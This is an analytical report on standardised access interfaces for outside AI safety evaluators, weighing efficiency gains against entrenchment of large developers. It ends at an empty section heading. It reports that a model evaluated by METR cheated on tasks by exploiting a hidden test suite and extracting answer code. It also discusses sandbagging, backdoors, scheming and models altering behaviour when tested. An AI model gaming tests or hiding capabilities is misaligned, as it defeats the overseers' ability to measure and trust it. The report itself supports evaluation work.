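# Common technical interfaces for outside AI safety evaluation and their effect on competition

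## What outside evaluators need from developers and what an interface could standardise

Outside AI safety evaluation is the testing of AI models by organisations that did not build them. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers, the companies that train these models, keep most of them on their own servers, so an outside evaluator usually works through a connection the developer opens. The access interface is this connection and its data formats and security controls. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found no shared international standard for such access and described developers' decisions about it as ad hoc. The Royal United Services Institute in London published the study with Google's support.

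A common technical interface would replace the separate arrangements with one specification that every developer implements and every approved evaluator can use. Whether this would open up evaluation or strengthen the leading companies depends a good deal on what the specification covers, because an evaluation involves much more than a connection to a model.

### One evaluation from request to report

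In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to its models, gave METR access to the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the working text the model produces before its answer. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot on risk reporting.

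METR then ran the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test). In one task, some of its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

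It nevertheless concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the documents arguably contributed more to the conclusion than the API did.

METR's report leaves out how its staff logged in and how many days they had. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes some of these practical details, but it is an old account, written before the British government institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Staff designed the experiments and drafted the report before connecting to the model, so they could spend the short access period on testing. They used one code name for the developer and another for the exercise. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality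 checks and reporting, while full testing by human experts could take several weeks. Hurel and colleagues recommend securing access with hardware security keys, multifactor authentication and accounts that expire automatically.

Logging is harder to standardise. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to log and review sessions to guard against model theft. UK AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, to protect the integrity of its questions. Both requests are reasonable, and a common interface would have to specify who records what and who can read the logs.

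OpenAI's review was the last step, and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and intellectual property. METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Evaluations and audits

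METR's work was mainly an evaluation, which tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms slightly differently. It uses "evaluation" for any measurement of models or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. It defines frontier AI auditing as a combination of the two.

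OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its safety practices and told METR about internal incidents. METR took account of both, whereas an auditor would have had to check the answers against records, systems and staff. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor still takes on trust. They say current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

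A technical interface can carry prompts, model outputs and perhaps internal signals, but it cannot provide the governance records and staff interviews an auditor also needs. This is one reason some evaluators have sought embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

### How deep the access goes

Black-box access means that the evaluator sends inputs and sees only outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. This is enough to distinguish a model that refuses a task from one that cannot do it, provided the developer also supplies a version without refusal training. METR used this kind of access to detect GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Its weakness is that evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

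Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and usually the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on the evaluator's own data. One useful signal is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model produces a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has roughly a 90% chance of never seeing it, since 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.905. With log-probabilities the evaluator can add up the values for the tokens in that answer and compute its likelihood directly:

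log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 given token 1) + …

The sum covers one exact wording, so each paraphrase needs its own calculation. Even so, the evaluator can use it to measure a rare behaviour that sampling would probably miss.

White-box access gives evaluators full access to a model's internals, including activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs) and gradients (how a change in one of the network's numbers would change the result). It also lets them fine-tune the model towards an objective of their choice. Evaluators can use this access to look for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on a test despite having the capability. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download.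 As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model. It is therefore a plausible extrapolation that the methods would work on frontier models.

Charnock and colleagues argue that model access is only one of three things an evaluator needs. The others are information about the model and time to use it. Their access levels, AL1 to AL3, bundle the three:

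| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box API, training checkpoints, a version without refusal training, chain of thought, safety filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to the filters |
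| Information | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, topics in the training data, summary statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations, inference settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Composition of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

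In practice, the access evaluators get has often fallen short of even the first column. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ample access in one row also does not make up for too little in another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through black-box queries even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset, and extensive documentation is of little use to a team with four days to read it.

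The levels have no legal force. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1, AL2 and AL3 correspond to those phrases in that order, but they concede that the Code can be read in other ways.

The access labels are already being used inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues adopted AL1 to AL3 four months later, but they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, where Charnock and colleagues have both at AL1. They also include the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, in AL3. Charnock and colleagues do not list the weights there, and note that an API can offer white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A contract that promised "AL3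 access" could therefore include the weights or leave them out. Similarly, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol reaches into AL2 on Hurel and colleagues' scheme but fits within AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

### Seven layers that a standard could cover

People who call for a common interface may have any of several things in mind. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation helps to separate them.

| Layer | What a standard would settle | GPT-5.6 Sol |
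| --- | --- | --- |
| Model queries | How an evaluator selects a model version, sends prompts and receives outputs | Two versions through OpenAI's API |
| Internal signals | Which signals are available, and in what format | Raw chain of thought; METR lists nothing deeper |
| Harness and task format | Prompts, tools, memory, retries and scoring | METR's own harness, plus OpenAI's guide to Codex |
| Security and egress | Logins, expiry, logging, and what information may leave the protected environment | Not public |
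| Documents | Which internal results, settings and incidents the developer shares | Questionnaire answers, benchmark scores, incidents |
| Contract terms | Confidentiality, length of access, liability, the right to publish | Non-disclosure agreement with approval by OpenAI |
| Reports | What an evaluator must disclose about methods, access and results | A public post after OpenAI's review |

Standardising one layer does not change the others. If OpenAI and every other developer had used an identical query format in June, METR would have saved some engineering time. But OpenAI would still have had the right to block conclusions, and the time horizon estimate would still have ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. Likewise, a template contract with strong publication rights would not help an evaluator who needs log-probabilities that the API does not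 return.

The harness, the software that runs the test, is the easiest layer to overlook because it sits between the model and the score. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves from view as the history grew. The company traced much of the model's poor showing to those two settings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but two evaluators with identical API access could still report very different results for the same model if they used different harnesses.

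Some standards for single layers already exist as drafts or guidance. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, which covers the reports layer, is a protocol for registering an evaluation plan in advance and reporting departures from it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers task design and scoring. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guidance advises evaluators always to score outputs the same way across models, but says that how strictly to fix prompts and settings depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models under equal conditions or find out the most each can do.

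That guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or of a model's behavioural tendencies, and it has no dedicated treatment of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol largely tested the model as such an agent. When NIST, the US standards institute, outlined a testing standard for AI in general, it also limited itself to a high-level framework without detailed technical specifications, because it considered methods to be still changing. The layers where standard-setters have made the most progress are thus mostly those that require the least from a developer's systems.

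### Kinds of fragmentation and entrenchment

Fragmentation means differences that force people to redo the same work or make results impossible to compare. It arises in three places, and a technical interface affects each differently.

Developers differ in what access they give evaluators and how they provide it. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public and that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator that works with three developers may have to negotiate three agreements and adapt its software three times. A common interface would reduce the software work, but it would reduce the negotiation only if the standard also covered contract terms.

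Evaluators use different tasks, harnesses and scoring rules. Some of this variation is wasteful, but some of it is the reason for having outside evaluators. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the large developers, counts independence of method among the benefits of third-party assessment, and UK AISI saw great value in several teams approaching the same problem in different ways. If every evaluator ran the same tests through the same harness, they would all miss the same problems. A good standard would make the differences visible and leave evaluators free to keep them.

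Hurel and colleagues warn that the EU, the UK and other jurisdictions could define "adequate access" differently, leaving evaluators who work across borders with contradictory requirements. The International Network exists partly to prevent this, and UK AISI expects its guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. But in February NIST (2026) wrote that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which represents the United States in the network, would continue to advocate for US interests there.

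Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a rule or standard gives to firms that already lead a market. A common interface could entrench both developers and evaluators. Among developers, it could favour the leaders if it copied their existing systems, or if building it cost a small company about as much as a large one. Among evaluators, it could favour organisations that already have security staff, accreditation and good relations with the developers. The risk among evaluators deserves more attention than it usually gets. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as relatively small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Hurel and colleagues would require a security assessment of each evaluator before access begins. That is sensible for anyone who will handle internal signals, but the cost will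 be a far greater burden for a team of five than for a firm of five hundred.

An interface could affect competition among developers and competition among evaluators differently. A free, open specification might help a new developer offer access cheaply, while its security conditions exclude small evaluators. Or accreditation might be easy to get but the interface expensive to run, in which case there would be more evaluators and the smaller developers would bear the burden.

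Writers on evaluator access have said little about any of this. Hurel and colleagues quote a warning that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research", but the warning is about restrictions on access, not a shared interface. Most of the evidence on entrenchment therefore has to come from other markets or from general arguments about AI regulation, and it applies imperfectly here.

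Supporters of a common interface argue that it would remove repeated work, make results easier to compare and let more evaluators test more models. Opponents argue that the largest developers would shape it around their own systems and absorb its costs most easily, so it would protect their lead. A third group would have developers and evaluators first agree on who gets which access, for how long and with what right to publish, and leave the choice of technology open while evaluation methods are still changing.

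## The case for one common interface

In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside AI evaluation. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers wanted more standardised evaluation processes and shared terminology. Later proposals are more specific, but they would standardise different things, and only a few include a technical interface.

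### What supporters would standardise

Hurel and colleagues want developers, evaluators and policymakers to use the same access tiers, either AL1 to AL3 or an alternative, and to state which kind of access each type of evaluation needs. They also want shared practices for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access. For example, an evaluator would request only the access its test requires, and it and the developer would work out procedures for security breaches and the discovery of dangerous capabilities. They would also collect data on which security threats occur, because the severity ratings in their risk matrix rest largely on expert judgement.

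They describe secure access as the infrastructure that enables evaluation, but they recommend neither a common API nor a system that developers and evaluators would run together. Participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 also wanted a shared framework before any definitive regulatory model, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, comes closer to proposing a common system. Its paper *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* (privacy-enhancing technologies) explains how OpenMined's PySyft library works. A researcher proposes a question remotely, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the model. OpenMined has tried this with Google and outside evaluators.

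OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls secure evaluation public infrastructure in an appeal for support, but there is a serious argument for the description. An evaluator that builds a secure testing system pays the whole cost, although others could use it, and a developer has little reason to build one that also works for its competitors. Both will probably build less than the field needs, which is a standard reason for public or philanthropic funding. OpenMined thanks the grant-maker Coefficient Giving for a multi-year commitment, and Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta for early support, so some of its early money came from companies whose models evaluators might test with PySyft. NIST has also agreed to use the software for evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

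Evaluators have their own reason to want such a system, because when they test a model through its developer's API, the developer can read their questions and could later train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concludes that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly. Better tools might also persuade developers to share more. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI assurance, suggests that such tools could allow greater access to models and sensitive information.

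Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, said at TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2026 that trust in a result depends largely on whether others can reproduce it and whether they have the necessary access to the model (Cadena 3, *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*). She saw a role here for open weights, which anyone can download. She also wanted much more standardisation of the qualifications that make someone an effective evaluator for a given task. None of this requires a common API. Hugging Face's Community Evals feature links models to benchmark datasets through reproducible specifications (InfoQ, 2026), but it standardises how people report scores and doesn't change access to closed models.

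The most direct request for an interface comes from Bucknall and Trager (2023), who recommended a "research API" for outside work on closed models in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*. They interviewed AI researchers and found that access needs vary greatly between research areas, so a single API would have to offer many functions or leave some researchers out. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) goes further and proposes a decentralised platform that would help standardise access protocols, evaluation software and safeguards for sharing data.

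### Four claimed gains

The most obvious benefit of a common interface is less repeated engineering. For GPT-5 alone, OpenAI coordinated outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Evaluators that run such tests for several developers have to adapt them to each developer's systems. The RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) calls for "portability", meaning that different organisations can run the same evaluation on different hardware without much extra work. It also calls for software that works with any model or agent design and makes evaluations almost "plug and play". It describes METR's Task Standard and Vivaria and the UK institute's Inspect as starting points, but says much remains to be standardised.

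Small evaluators would probably benefit most in proportion to their size. The UK institute assessed 30 models in two years, by Hurel and colleagues' count, and a government body can assign engineers to several developers at once. A university group usually cannot do this, but with a common interface it could write a test once and offer it to every developer.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises Apollo's argument that an outside evaluator specialising in scheming can pool its expertise across several companies, because detecting scheming has little to do with what makes one company's product better than another's. This would be easier if the evaluator's tools worked at all of them, but it would still have to pay for the security measures that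 developers require.

A common interface could make it easier for small developers to have their models evaluated. Evaluators have good reason to adapt their software to the best-known models first, so a newcomer may have to wait or pay for the work itself. A newcomer that implemented the common interface could use tests that evaluators had already written. Paskov and colleagues suggest that portability may "reduce pressure for industry concentration from regulation costs". This is one of the few direct claims that standardising evaluation would help competition, but it is a single clause in a paper that had not completed peer review, and it concerns evaluation software in general. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

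Supporters also expect a common interface to make results more comparable. Paskov and colleagues define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. They want evaluators to document the hardware, software libraries and prompting methods behind a result, and an interface could record many of these settings automatically. This could be useful in the EU, where the AI Act lets the developer, the EU's AI Office and independent experts acting for that office all evaluate the same model. If their results differed, the records would show whether their settings also differed. Some differences would remain even with identical settings. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten runs of one science benchmark gave noisy results. A shared record also would not make a comparison fair if the harness suited one model better than another.

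### A worked example

If twelve evaluators each work with six developers, and each pair builds its own connection, they need 6 × 12 = 72 connections. With a common interface, each organisation writes one adapter, a piece of software that translates between its own systems and the shared format, for a total of 6 + 12 = 18 adapters. If each connection or adapter takes three person-weeks to build, the connections take 216 person-weeks and the adapters take 54. The common interface saves 162 person-weeks, minus the time spent writing and maintaining the standard.

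New entrants would save an even larger share of the work. A thirteenth evaluator would need 18 person-weeks to connect to all six developers separately, and a seventh developer would need 36 to connect to all twelve evaluators. With the common interface, either would need three person-weeks.

However, the example assumes that everyone works with everyone. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which some major AI companies gave outsiders almost no access to their non-public models. If only 20 pairs work together, the separate connections take 60 person-weeks and the adapters still take 54. Two people working on the standard for a month would use up more than the six person-weeks saved. If the 20 connections already exist, switching would add 54 person-weeks of work to the 60 already done.

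The break-even point is easy to calculate:

pairs needed = 18 + (cost of the standard in person-weeks ÷ 3)

A standard that takes 90 person-weeks, roughly two people's work for a year, breaks even at 48 pairs, or two-thirds of all possible pairs.

The example also treats all three weeks as engineering that an adapter can replace, and the little evidence available suggests otherwise. In a 2026 pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a group that works on auditing AI companies, tested a Google model with OpenMined's software. The technical report put the extra computing cost below 5%, according to MINT Research, and located the main expense in legal agreements and code review. It was the first evaluation of its kind, so these costs were probably higher than they would be in routine use. But suppose that only one of the three weeks is engineering and each pair has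 to repeat the other two. The totals in person-weeks, before the cost of the standard, are then:

| Pairs working together | Separate connections | Common interface, if all three weeks are engineering | Common interface, if one week is engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | 216 | 54 | 162 |
| 48 | 144 | 54 | 114 |
| 20 | 60 | 54 | 58 |

Even with all 72 pairs, the saving falls from 162 person-weeks to 54. A template contract could recover some of the difference, but that is a separate standard.

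The case therefore depends on many more pairs of developers and evaluators working together, and there are some signs that their number is growing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding such work. From 2028, an Illinois law will also require outside audits of the largest developers. Still, each of the six companies could keep its pledge by working with a single evaluator. That would take only six connections, while a common interface would need at least seven adapters, one for each developer and at least one for an evaluator.

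The economic case for a common interface is stronger for access that developers do not yet provide, because few existing connections would need replacing. MINT Research describes one candidate, Apollo's proposal for "training-run assessments". Outside evaluators would examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs, because scheming might appear during training and disappear from view before release. Even the simplest version requires access to large amounts of raw chain of thought. Apollo would protect this material by keeping the work on machines the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave them. Without a common design, each developer would have to work out these protections for itself.

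Suppose that such a deep connection takes 30 person-weeks, and that four specialised evaluators each work with all six developers. Their 24 separate connections would take 720 person-weeks. With a common interface, the ten adapters would take 300 and the standard another 90, saving 330. The interface saves work even with only 24 pairs because every evaluator works with every developer. But this example has four evaluators instead of twelve, so the largest savings may come from a small circle of trusted specialists. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the interface would make entry easier for small evaluators.

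### What an adapter cannot supply

Evaluators could also manage without an agreed standard by sharing a free library that translates between the six developers' APIs. They would need six translators and twelve connections to the library, again 18 pieces of software, and no developer would have to agree to anything. For ordinary prompts and answers, this is a good objection to a formal standard. A standard might save some maintenance when an API changes, but probably not enough to justify years of negotiation.

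The objection fails for signals that a developer does not expose. If a developer returns only text and no log-probabilities, an evaluator has to sample about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once, and about three million for a one-in-a-million behaviour. An adapter can put that developer's data in the same format as everyone else's, but it cannot supply missing log-probabilities, raw chain of thought or early versions of a model. Outside testers worked with early checkpoints of GPT-5 because OpenAI chose to provide them.

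This gap may matter more as models improve. Participants at RUSI's May event saw evaluations based mainly on API access as increasingly limited, partly because models may recognise a test and change their behaviour. They thought evaluators might need raw chain of thought and information about a model's internal representations. Apollo Research (2026) warns that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Apollo would benefit from deeper access because it conducts such evaluations, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

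A common interface solves this problem only if developers have to supply the signals. A specification could define a field for log-probabilities and still let every developer leave it empty. The field would at least make the omission easy to report, but a law, a contract or customer pressure would have to make developers fill it in. Someone would also have to decide which fields are mandatory and revise the list as methods change. Paskov and colleagues would have a vetted group of independent researchers maintain evaluation standards within the bodies that the EU's AI Act created. They support standards but warn that a standard nobody updates could do more harm than good.

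## The case that a common interface would protect the largest companies

Whoever chooses an interface's mandatory fields also decides which developers have the most work to do. If a specification required log-probabilities in a format that OpenAI already used, OpenAI would have little to change, while its competitors would have to adapt. Even a neutral design would cost a small company a larger share of its income than it would cost a large one. Most of this case comes from economic theory and disputes over AI regulation.

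### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the basic mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). In their model, a large firm competes with many small ones that have to accept the market price. A new rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms supply less at any given price, and the market price goes up. If the large firm keeps its output constant, then:

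change in its profit = output × (rise in price − rise in its own average cost)

Suppose the rule adds $1 per unit to the large firm's costs and $4 to its rivals', and the price rises by $3. The large firm then earns $2 more on each unit, even after its compliance costs. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss first, as a firm that undercuts its rivals might.

An evaluation interface fits this model imperfectly because its cost would be mostly fixed, roughly the same for a thousand customers as for a million. A fixed cost doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so in theory it raises prices only if it is high enough to drive some small companies out of the market or keep them from entering.

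Suppose a conforming interface costs $3 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 6% for one with $50 million. If the smaller company left the market and the larger one picked up a tenth of the smaller company's sales at a 60% margin, it would earn an extra $3 million a year, enough to cover the cost of its own interface.

A free shared implementation could reduce the cost. If the small company normally keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, cutting the cost to $0.3 million would mean the interface took 6% of that profit instead of 60%. The burden relative to revenue would still be 200 times heavier for the small company, but that ratio is a poor guide to whether the company survives.

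| Annual cost | Share of $10 billion in revenue | Share of $50 million in revenue | Share of the small company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 million | 0.03% | 6% | 60% |
| $2 million | 0.02% | 4% | 40% |
| $0.3 million | 0.003% | 0.6% | 6% |

The middle row may be the most realistic. Free code doesn't remove the work of negotiating contracts and carrying out reviews, which were the main expense in AVERI's pilot with Google. If engineering made up a third of the $3 million and the shared implementation removed all of it, the small company would still pay $2 million. Supporters who propose open-source software as the solution to entrenchment therefore need to show that software is most of the cost.

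### Authorship, infrastructure and sales

Even a standard that was cheap to comply with could favour large companies if they wrote it, if they owned the infrastructure it ran on, or if customers began to require it.

Large developers can afford to send engineers to every standards meeting, and they have working systems to propose as a starting point. A company whose API became the model for the specification might also time revisions to suit its own product releases. A default harness built around one developer's tools, such as OpenAI's Codex, could give that developer a similar advantage. This could all happen without bad intentions, because engineers reasonably prefer designs they know work.

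A standard could make smaller developers dependent on a competitor's infrastructure, even if this isn't apparent from its text. AVERI's pilot ran on Google's cloud, which is unremarkable for a test of a Google model. But if a standard accepted only a few secure facilities and Google owned one of them, a smaller developer might have to pay Google to have its model evaluated. Google would also control the price and the waiting time. A standard could avoid much of this by specifying the security properties a facility must have and accepting any provider that demonstrates them.

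The sales route could be the harshest, because a company that can't meet a buyer's condition loses the whole sale. A voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice once enough banks, hospitals and government agencies require it. Every developer would then have to pay the fixed cost or give up those customers.

### The federal review framework of 2026

All of these concerns except the one about infrastructure appear in a current American dispute, though it is about government review, not a common interface for independent evaluators. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework,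 developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order gives AI companies significant influence over which models the government tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

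On August 4, the White House went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not define those capabilities or risks. It excludes open models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration also generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

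A company outside the framework's scope avoids the cost of review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but she also reports a worry that customers may turn to "government-approved" closed models instead. The order does not make review a condition of purchase, but it directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer whose model the government had reviewed could plausibly have an advantage with these customers.

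Exclusion from the conversations is harder to defend, because a company that knows the rules can prepare for them. Axios' sources described high-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use a model during review. A developer that learned this in August could build the necessary systems before its next release. One that wasn't invited would have to guess, or wait until it had a model good enough to get an invitation. Stan (2026) makes this objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

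On September 9, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench their models and "enable regulatory capture", in which companies steer rules meant to restrain them to their own benefit. The signatories ranged from the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, but included no well-known AI developer. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some passages. They gave no example of a developer that had lost a customer or delayed a product because of the secrecy, though the framework had been complete for only five weeks.

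### The administration's reasons and what happened next

The order presents cooperation with industry as a way to improve security and protect intellectual property without "overly burdensome regulation". It explicitly rules out using these provisions to authorise mandatory licensing. There are sensible reasons to classify the benchmark, since publishing the questions could help attackers or let developers train their models on the answers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests some of the secrecy may be unavoidable.

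These reasons apply less well to the rules for taking part. The order did not designate the framework as classified, and the White House official told Axios only that the government would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside input.

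Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the non-profit's lawsuit, filed on September 1, to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy argued that the administration had a history of making companies compete for favourable treatment. A confidential process would make such favouritism hard to detect, whether it helped a large company or a small one.

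On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which the government claimed exemptions 1, 3 and 5, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents. The exemption 1 claim seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless parts of the framework are classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

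Small developers also can't learn much from the government's test results. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the federal centre that assesses AI models has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money.

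The government has continued to work out details with the largest companies. On December 3, officials met the six companies that had signed September's voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If auditors design their first methods around these six companies' systems, later entrants may have to adapt to choices they had no part in, even without a formal standard.

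### Most critics are attacking licensing

The best-known objections concern government control over releases. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the September letter, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) use nearly the same description. Cato Institute (2026) focuses on the hidden criteria and the unnamed participants. None of these objections concerns a shared API or data format, and an evaluator could use a common interface without any power to block a release.

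The evidence for de facto licensing also doesn't clearly show that it entrenches the largest companies. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme became involuntary within weeks. Its examples are the administration's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable model and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the government's apparent request. Each hurt a leading developer and probably gave its competitors some time to catch up.

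The companies' lobbying is also ambiguous evidence. In June, OpenAI called for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* says that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies, and attributes OpenAI's position to genuine safety concerns and business interests. A company could make the same proposal to raise its rivals' costs or because it sincerely wanted safer AI.

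CyberScoop reports that industry members lobbied against an earlier draft of the order, which would have allowed the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, called the reduction to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases. Unlike a fixed cost, the cost of waiting 60 more days is roughly proportional to the sales a company postpones, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could lose far more than one with $50 million. Large developers therefore have reason to welcome a rule that requires expensive systems but oppose one that delays their products.

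The worry among small developers is also less well documented than the criticism from think tanks. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs fear entrenchment, but she doesn't name any of them. Evaluators can download open-weight models, so they already have white-box access to them. A common interface could burden the developers of these models needlessly if it also required them to run a special server. To avoid this, the standard would have to accept downloadable weights as meeting its access requirements.

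### The cost of having no standard route

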